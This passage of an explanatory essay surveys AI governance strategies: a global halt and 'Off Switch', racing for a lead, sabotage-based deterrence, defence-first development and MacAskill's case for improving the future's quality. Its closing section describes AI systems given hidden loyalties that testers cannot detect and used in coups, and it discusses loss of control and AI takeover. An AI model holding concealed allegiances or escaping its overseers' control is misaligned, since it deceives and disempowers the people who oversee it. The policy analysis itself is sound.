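Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build the Off Switch, the ability to halt AI development, rather than to halt it immediately. Governments would need control of the chips, the legal power to shut down a project, agreement on who gives the order, and ways to check that other countries have stopped too. They could use the switch for anything from a short pause after an accident to a ban lasting decades. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the paper calls a global halt the only sufficient response and recommends starting with the Off Switch if a halt isn't politically feasible yet.

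People can want the Off Switch without agreeing about the danger, but it protects against misaligned AI only if someone uses it in time. Governments may act too late if they wait for proof, since there might be no warning accident, but they will soon lose support if they act on every alarm. A halt may also stop being possible. Few companies can currently make advanced chips, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, but better algorithms and new chip factories would make a halt harder to enforce.

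Barnett and Scher acknowledge that some parts of the Off Switch, such as export controls on chips and protection against theft, would also help the United States keep its lead. A funder who wants a halt should probably prioritise the parts least useful for racing, such as ways for countries to check what is happening in each other's data centres.

### Proposals for an international halt

Proposals for a treaty predate Barnett and Scher's paper. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published by MIRI in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

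- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered it.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would track down the chips that already exist.
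- Nobody may do research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.
- The coalition would answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could ultimately disrupt the offender's project.

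Countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the agreement would be enough if countries adopted it then, but that AI progress could weaken it. They accepted that the political will didn't exist and proposed starting with transparency measures.

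ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, is trying to create that political will. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year and brought together over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI's plan is for enough countries to come to fear superintelligence as much as nuclear war, then pass national bans and enforce an international one with inspections and sanctions.

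These results show that a team of fewer than 15 people can get lawmakers' attention. They don't show that the lawmakers would vote for a ban, since recognising a threat is much easier than giving up an industry. Some of the campaign's methods also worked better than others. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers brought in only about five to ten supporters.

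*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligence reached legislatures in both the United States and Britain in 2026. The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit, and that both versions were still in committee in November.

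The ban could reach further than the pause. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes some models already on sale.

Support has also come from inside the industry. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that in August more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to pace AI development. Pacing could mean much less than halting, so we can't assume they all support MIRI's position.

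### Accumulated hardware

Suppose countries stop training frontier models for ten years, but factories keep making AI chips and researchers keep improving their methods. When the halt ends or breaks down, a developer could put ten years of chips and ideas into one training run. AI might then jump past levels it would otherwise have reached gradually, and people would have little chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

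The jump could be very large. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do the work of about 3,900 today, and a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start of the halt. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that the computing needed may fall closer to 60-fold a year for capabilities that someone has already reached. At that rate, it would fall 3,600-fold in two years.

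This is the main reason the draft agreement restricts research as well as training. If the restrictions worked, only hardware would accumulate. Scher and colleagues think that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspectors to prevent misuse. Countries therefore give up less by joining, but the agreement is more fragile, because a government that expelled the inspectors would already have much of what it needed to resume development.

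A jump in AI capabilities after a halt is also less bad when compared with having no halt at all. Chips and ideas would accumulate no faster during a halt than without one, and probably more slowly, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for training. AI would therefore be unlikely to end up further ahead than if nobody had stopped. The world would have gained time, but progress would have been less gradual. The objection is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end date, or one that limits only training. It is much weaker against a long halt that ends with one monitored project, unless that halt collapses.

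### Delayed benefits

In November 2026, an Arizona congresswoman called for a pause, and a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). MIRI's answer to this concern is that existing models and narrow medical systems would remain available. That makes a halt less harmful, but it would still delay cures if more general systems would find them sooner.

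A rough calculation suggests that the case for a halt is much stronger if we count future generations. Suppose a twenty-year halt cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that advanced AI would otherwise have prevented a third of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Counting only people alive today, the halt saves 5% of 8 billion lives on average, which is 400 million. But it also fails to prevent 20 million deaths a year for twenty years, which is the same number. If we add future generations and use Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the halt saves another 5 trillion lives on average, and the deaths from delay hardly affect the comparison.

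The objection is therefore serious for people who count only those alive today and weak for longtermists, provided that the halt eventually ends. A permanent halt might itself prevent humanity from reaching most of its potential. MIRI's draft includes conditions for lifting the restrictions. The proposed American ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, although a later Congress could repeal it.

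### Enforcement and power

To enforce a halt, governments would have to track chips, watch data centres and question researchers, and they could turn those powers against their critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI adds that the danger of lock-in is greater if one country imposes a halt after winning the race, and relatively low if many countries build the Off Switch together.

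The comparison with a handful of executives holds only if the company's superintelligence is aligned, which MIRI thinks unlikely. It is a good answer to people who are less pessimistic about alignment, but on MIRI's premises the alternative to a halt is extinction, so the risk of tyranny is worth accepting.

The draft agreement would itself concentrate power. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs it, because a small council can act quickly. Those two governments would therefore have great influence over which AI research the rest of the world could do. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards, though giving more countries a veto would slow the council down. If the restrictions on research failed, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems, and enforcement would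 become more intrusive. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

### States that carry on

One danger of a halt is that some countries would ignore it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

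MIRI replies that an agreement can work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could hold outsiders back. This is a good answer for most states but a poor one for China, which is why the draft treats Chinese membership as essential. If sanctions failed against a nuclear power, the coalition would have to attack its AI projects or let them continue. That would recreate the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which Barnett and Scher rate as carrying a high risk of war.

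Barnett and Scher also suggest that the United States could pause first and use its lead to negotiate, since accepting the losses from a pause would show that it took the danger seriously. Six months is a short time to agree on a treaty with inspections, so this would probably work only if much of the treaty were ready beforehand.

How much a careful country loses by stopping alone depends on whether it matters who builds superintelligence. If every developer would lose control of it, the country gives up no safety by stopping while others carry on, and it gains a few months. But if careful developers are even modestly more likely to keep control, stopping alone may throw that advantage away.

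## The case for letting development continue and steering it

Some people who take these dangers seriously expect somebody to build very powerful AI whatever campaigners achieve. Rather than halting development, their first goal is to influence who leads and what developers build first. One group wants a careful company or a coalition of democracies to stay well ahead. Another wants many developers to carry on under common rules, with protective technology arriving before dangerous technology. Others think an open bid for the lead would provoke an attack, and propose that rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

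### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner makes the case for a lead in superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists might fit a century of weapons research into less than ten years. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had weapons technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and better defences could stop its missiles.

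A large lead would give the leading developer time to work on safety. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better successors so quickly that progress speeds up dramatically. If developers in the middle of one could no longer tell whether their newest system was trustworthy, a two-year lead would let them stop for six months, or switch much of their computing power to alignment research, and still be well ahead. Aschenbrenner expects that developers with only a two-month lead would carry on, for fear of what a rival would do first.

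The leader would also have bargaining power. Once rivals saw that they couldn't win, the leader would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. The precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could come first. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' head start in AI could be decisive, a state that cheated might gain complete dominance.

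A lead in AI is easy to lose, and Aschenbrenner expects China to compete by building faster and stealing algorithms. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China stole a system that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and perhaps run it with less caution. He therefore wants AI companies to put securing their work ahead of almost everything else.

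The same reasoning applies to a careful company, but a national lead doesn't give any one company time to be careful. If two American companies are two months apart, neither can stop for six months without ending up months behind the other, whatever their lead over China. A government that wanted to use the national lead would have to regulate both companies or take over their work.

Others have since called for a lead. Katzke and Futerman quote an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 argued for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use its lead to work on safety, because in October 2026 they saw little sign that the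 Trump administration cared whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the usual assumptions behind a race and argue that anyone who holds them should refuse to race. There are two assumptions:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its military capability has to jump, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. Its AI also has to overcome nuclear deterrence.
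2. States understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing, so there is nobody to beat. The project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because China would keep pace if it could steal the project's work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. In one war game about an AI race, the players who were behind regularly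 resorted to military conflict, though they risked much less than governments do.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the danger is greater if the assumptions behind the race are true. An AI that could defeat every army would be especially dangerous to lose control of. And for one state to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve very quickly, which would leave developers little time to adapt their methods of control.

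Finally, the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals. They could stage a coup that the courts and legislature might be unable to stop, ending the democracy the United States had raced to protect. A racing project would also have to be quick and secret, so the public would have no say in how it worked.

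A government might accept all this and still race because it expects its rival to. It would then be treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

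On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. So inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But this depends heavily on what a lone racer gains. If racing alone were worth 9, a state should hold back only if it thinks that chance is above one half. If it were worth more than 10, each state would want to race even if certain that the other had stopped.

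### Which premises a defender can reject

The easiest assumption to give up is that superintelligence would bring a sudden jump in military power. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable an arsenal. If even superintelligence couldn't defeat a nuclear power, China would have less reason to attack, and a lead would still give more time for safety. But Aschenbrenner's bargain would be much harder to strike, because it depends on China knowing that it has lost. The remaining case is for staying generally ahead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman say doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

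A defender can also argue that the two states do not understand the stakes at the same time. Aschenbrenner thinks that Chinese leaders haven't yet grasped what superintelligence would mean but will as AI improves. The United States would then be building a lead for the day China joins the race, which answers the objection that there is nobody to beat. But an American race may itself draw China in. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that the two countries' AI programmes still lack the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip sales to China. The argument for building a lead therefore depends on whether China would race even if the United States did not, which nobody knows.

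Even if China understood the stakes, it might not attack, because it would fear retaliation for a strike on American soil and might expect to catch up by copying. A credible promise to leave China alone would reduce the danger further, but no promise made before superintelligence exists would clearly bind the United States afterwards. Delaney suggests building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though the United States may be reluctant to accept that constraint.

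People who think alignment is fairly easy can accept that losing control would be terrible and still think it unlikely. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If the country considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections could cut the 20% to below 10%, holding back would be safer.

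The disagreement is partly about inspections. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about them because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from most civilian AI. They admit that inspections would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence with much less computing power or across many scattered sites. The line between civilian and dangerous projects may also already be blurred. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, and these companies also sell everyday AI products.

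The Manhattan Trap is therefore a strong argument against a government project that openly seeks dominance. It is a much weaker argument against a modest lead from better security and more chips, provided rivals can see that the leader isn't about to use that lead against them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject both a moratorium and a race for dominance. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would ban, and because nobody could verify that others were obeying. A secret American project in the desert would fail because satellites would spot it and China would not sit and wait for it to finish. Their own strategy has three parts:

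- Deterrence means threatening to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, as in Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
- Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license and track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and AI companies would protect their models and check who their customers are.
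- Competitiveness means that each state builds up its own strength. For the United States, this includes making advanced chips at home, because the West relies on Taiwan for them and China might invade.

A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could lose control of the AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and gain power over everybody else. States would therefore interfere before the project was complete. They could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly attack the cooling and power systems of data centres, and only after that launch missile strikes. The project would be hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

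In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Their example is 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, it would fit ten years of AI development into one. They think anyone who started a recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

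States would have to maintain the standoff. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want states to leave their AI projects vulnerable. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope AI will make countries richer and friendlier, and that states can then carry out a slow recursion together and share the benefits.

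### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching penalties to it. This requires a clear red line and a credible threat, and MIRI argues that MAIM as proposed doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. One problem is that a state whose project is under threat has little to lose by continuing, since it loses the project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

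The red line is also blurry, because AI capabilities improve bit by bit. Critics worry that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts put it at months to years, and that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

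Nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide to AI sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and almost certain to bring retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say it doesn't matter, because states would use sabotage to stop a project early, not to punish it afterwards. They argue that sabotage could therefore work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

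AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states could also attack too early because they had misread a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this could happen in any race to superintelligence. That's fair, but it doesn't show that their plan reduces the danger, and states that had prepared for sabotage might be quicker to use it. Their best answer is that inspections would reduce mistakes. But if the plan relies on inspections, it needs much of the verification that they say a moratorium lacks, though they think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to develop that verification.

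Delaney gives rough probabilities for the steps in the argument, assuming the United States is ahead of China. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The whole sequence has a probability of about 25%. These are guesses, but they also imply about a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. This wouldn't always lead to war, but it means the strategy could go badly wrong about two-thirds as often as it worked.

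Whether sabotage is worth the risk of war depends on how bad the war would be, how much extra time would help alignment, and how good a future shared with China would be. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that an aligned future is worth 1 if the United States leads it and 0.9 if it is shared, and that an unaligned future is worth 0. The slowdown is then worth 0.72 and an American race 0.5. If sabotage leads to a slowdown 60% of the time, it beats the race only if the other 40% of cases are worth more than 0.17 on average. A longtermist might think that a war from which humanity recovered would be worth more than that, but a war that ended civilisation would not.

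### Many developers, with defence first

Both a lead and a sabotage regime focus on a few powerful states. Defensive acceleration aims for a world where many people can have advanced technology because most of it protects more than it threatens. Buterin wants this partly to avoid relying on a single leader, and it would also reduce the danger that Katzke and Futerman see in a small group controlling superintelligence. Under a related strategy, cooperative development, companies and countries keep building AI under shared safety rules.

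Continuing AI development while steering it works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a rule for technologies with both good and bad uses. Those that help defenders more than attackers should be spread widely, and those that help attackers more and could cause a catastrophe should be restricted. If a technology helps attackers more but can do only limited damage, the right policy is open to debate.

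Some people think AI often helps attackers. Someone who releases an engineered virus can infect many people before scientists find a treatment. Software for power grids and water systems may go without security updates for years because operators can't shut the systems down or the supplier has gone out of business. Web browsers such as Chrome are safer because their developers update them often. Developing defences first therefore looks more promising for well-maintained software than for biology or old infrastructure. Restrictions could complement this approach by giving people time to improve the weak spots, for example by stockpiling protective equipment.

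Defence against a misaligned superintelligence is harder, because the defenders would probably need equally capable AI that they could trust. Rendall and colleagues think it will take more research to find out whether developers can make superintelligence favour defence. They also warn that when many actors can build superintelligence, the least cautious one may decide the outcome. For example, if ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of releasing a system that nobody could control, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did. The strategy therefore needs shared rules, and somebody would have to enforce them on developers who didn't want to join.

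Joint safety research requires less of governments. Rendall and colleagues argue that it might succeed even if attempts to limit AI failed, because it would make the first developer of superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. The research would help whichever developer was first, so a funder could support it without knowing who that would be.

### How the approaches rank goals

The ratings below are rough judgements about what each approach implies.

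| Goal | A lead for one side | Deterrence by sabotage | Many developers, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | High, to slow rivals | High, mainly to track chips and keep them from terrorists | Mixed, since they can enforce rules but damage cooperation |
| Company security | Highest, and strong enough to stop rival states | High, but only strong enough to stop terrorists | High for the most dangerous models |
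| Defensive research | Useful | Useful, while restrictions buy time | Highest |
| Shared standards | Later, once the lead is secure | Early, to agree red lines and inspections | Early, to bind every developer |

The approaches differ most on how far to take company security. Aschenbrenner wants it to stop Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is implausible and would do harm. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorist groups and employees who want to leak models.

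Delaney lists what each side should therefore want. People who prefer deterrence should avoid the highest level of security and put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. People who prefer an American race should strengthen data centres against attack, spread training across many sites and commit the United States to severe retaliation for sabotage. A funder who backed both lists would be paying to make data centres both easier and harder to attack.

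In the opening example, a project that helps AI companies keep out criminals and terrorists fits all three approaches. A project that aims to keep out the Chinese state fits only the first, or perhaps the third if it covers only the most dangerous models.

The approaches also differ on when to agree on rules. The United States may lose China's trust if it waits until its lead is secure, but if it shares too much before anyone can check what China is doing, it may lose the lead it was supposed to use to improve safety. Better ways to check what is happening inside data centres would make both mistakes less harmful. Delaney thinks research on such checks is worth funding whichever side one takes on sabotage, as are technical alignment work and efforts to make the American government more attentive to AI risks.

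## The case for looking beyond survival

Halting AI development, building a lead and deterring rivals are mostly ways to help humanity survive the arrival of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for putting survival first. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he proposed Maxipok, the rule that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argued that so many future lives are at stake that even a tiny reduction in that risk could outweigh almost any other good.

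Maxipok supports preventing permanent dictatorship as well as extinction, but it places no value on improving a future that is already acceptable. If a future that achieved half of humanity's potential counted as OK, Maxipok would provide no reason to aim for one that achieved all of it.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks focusing on survival leaves out much of what longtermists could do. He makes this case with colleagues at Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how society can prepare for very rapid AI progress.

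### Survival times quality

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the value of the long-term future as a product:

Value of the future = (chance of surviving this century) × (quality of the future if humanity survives)

Quality is the value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly reach. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the expected quality is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the value of the future. One more point of quality adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or eight times as much. Removing all the risk to survival would add 0.02, the same as raising quality from 10% to 12.5%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72.

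The result depends on the starting figures. The first three rows below use figures from *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), a more technical version of the argument. The last two use figures for someone who thinks humanity probably won't survive.

| Chance of survival | Quality | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.008 |
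| 95% | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.0065 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default. They would be near the bottom of the table, and for them a point of survival is worth at least as much as a point of quality. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill accepts that parts of his case may seem very weak to people who think an AI takeover is very likely.

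The factor of eight also partly reflects the choice of units. Raising survival from 80% to 81% makes the future 1.25% more valuable, while raising quality from 10% to 11% makes it 10% more valuable. A one-point gain in quality is a much bigger proportional change, so we should expect it to be harder to achieve.

Quality is low in these examples because MacAskill compares the future with the best feasible one. He thinks even a "common-sense utopia" of happy, free people living at peace might fall far short of that. Someone who thinks such a utopia would be nearly as good as possible should give quality a much higher figure. At 70%, a percentage point of survival adds 0.007 and a percentage point of quality adds 0.008, so the two are almost equal.

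Even if only a few kinds of future come close to the best, we might still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. The 10% figure therefore depends on the assumption that future people will often fail to aim at the best outcome, or will disagree about what it is.

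The chance of survival and the quality of the future may also be linked. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, quality is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, quality is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it happened in the badly run world, so the future they saved has an expected quality of only 1.9%. A percentage point of survival is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed. This only follows if the work reduces risk mostly in the badly run world. If it reduced risk by one percentage point in both worlds, a point of survival would still be worth 0.001.

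Another adjustment, however, weakens the case for working on quality. An expected quality of 10% might mean that most futures are about 10% as good as they could be, or that nine in ten are worthless and the rest are close to the best possible. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Fin Moorhouse, points out that if the outcome is almost settled either way, nobody can do much to change it. On their numbers, this makes work on quality about half as promising, which would reduce the factor of eight to about four.

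### Whether futures come in two kinds

Maxipok can also lead to harmful choices, like any rule that puts one outcome strictly first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in some authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. The 5% loss outweighs the 1% gain from removing the risk, so the world government would do harm overall. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it because it lowers the risk of extinction.

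The example depends on knowing that the loss would be about 5%. If the loss were 0.5%, the world government would be worth having. Nobody can estimate the long-term cost of a constitution that precisely, and a small extinction risk may be easier to estimate than a small loss of quality. So the example shows that Maxipok can fail, but it doesn't give officials a practical way to tell when it does.

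If nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, maxipok would rarely go wrong, because the only useful thing to do would be to make the excellent ones more likely. MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* considers three reasons to believe that futures divide this way.

One objection to looking beyond survival is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. One reply is that all power might end up with one immortal dictator, who could learn what was good and not care, or refuse to hear arguments that might change their mind.

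One argument for focusing on survival is that there might be a ceiling on how good a future can be, and most surviving futures might get close to it. The ceiling would have to be low enough that most futures reach it, but high enough that today's world is far below it. There also seems to be no matching floor on how bad a future can be. If there isn't, futures would still differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

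Finally, the best use of resources might be so valuable that every other use is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they think different groups will probably divide up the resources of space. If people who put those resources to the best use control a third of them, the future is worth about a third of the maximum, and raising that share makes it better.

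A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a better defence of Bostrom in reply to *Against Maxipok*. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, so a few futures of intermediate value don't refute it. It would still be a good guide if most lasting mistakes destroyed more than 90% of the future's value, since those would count as existential catastrophes anyway. This seems plausible for dictatorships, but less so for the division of space, where a group with good values could easily end up with 40% of the territory instead of 50%.

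MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Preventing an AI takeover would still qualify, and so would writing the first laws on the rights of digital beings.

### How hard quality is to improve

MacAskill thinks work on the quality of the future is much more neglected than work on survival, and roughly guesses the difference at 10 to 100 times. Most people don't want to die, and he expects them to spend more on safety as the dangers become obvious. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. But hardly anyone would pay to make sure people in the distant future use other star systems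 well.

If solving the whole quality problem would do 36 times as much good as removing all the risk, and quality is ten times as neglected, it could be 360 times less tractable and still be as good a use of money. That difference is larger than the 100-fold range within which the tractability of most problems seems to fall. But this calculation overstates the case for quality, because the factor of 36 applies to the whole problem, including popular causes such as defending democracy. The most neglected parts, such as the law of deep space, would bring only some of the gain.

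MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on quality fails, it is probably because the work isn't tractable enough. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but nobody can set rules for space or for the treatment of AI systems without persuading governments. Some work on quality also goes against the interests of people alive today, who may not want to give up cheap AI labour for the sake of AI welfare. And it took many years to build the field of AI safety, so a field that starts now might not be ready before superintelligence arrives. He concludes only that work on quality is about as important as work on survival.

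Gains in quality also have to last. Sceptics think that only extinction has permanent effects, and that the effects of wars, dictatorships and new moral ideas all fade over thousands of years. At 80% survival and 10% quality, a gain in quality with less than a one in eight chance of lasting would be worth less than an equal gain in survival.

Forethought replies that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, and that AI makes it possible. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original, so the constitution need never drift. Space settlement could also lead to lock-in. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack across interstellar distances, whoever settles it first may keep it. Temporary power could become permanent too. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use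 that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty build the AI that made the regime permanent.

Lock-in might not be complete. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* suggested that an AI system with fixed values would keep learning about the world and might come to understand those values differently. But if lock-in is possible at all, the sceptics' argument only reduces the value of work on quality. That value would be close to zero only if lasting effects were very unlikely.

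### Goals that become more important

Preventing AI-enabled coups becomes a high priority on this view, although Maxipok already supports it when a coup would lead to a permanent and terrible regime. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three dangers, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarises along with possible remedies:

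- AI systems could be loyal to one person, who would then have no need of soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. Governments could require official AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. Someone involved in building them could give them a hidden allegiance that testers could not detect, and governments might then adopt them widely. Testing would have to improve, and companies would have to limit what even their senior executives could change.
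- A small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems. It could then plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop it. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and companies could disclose enough about their systems for outsiders to notice the danger.

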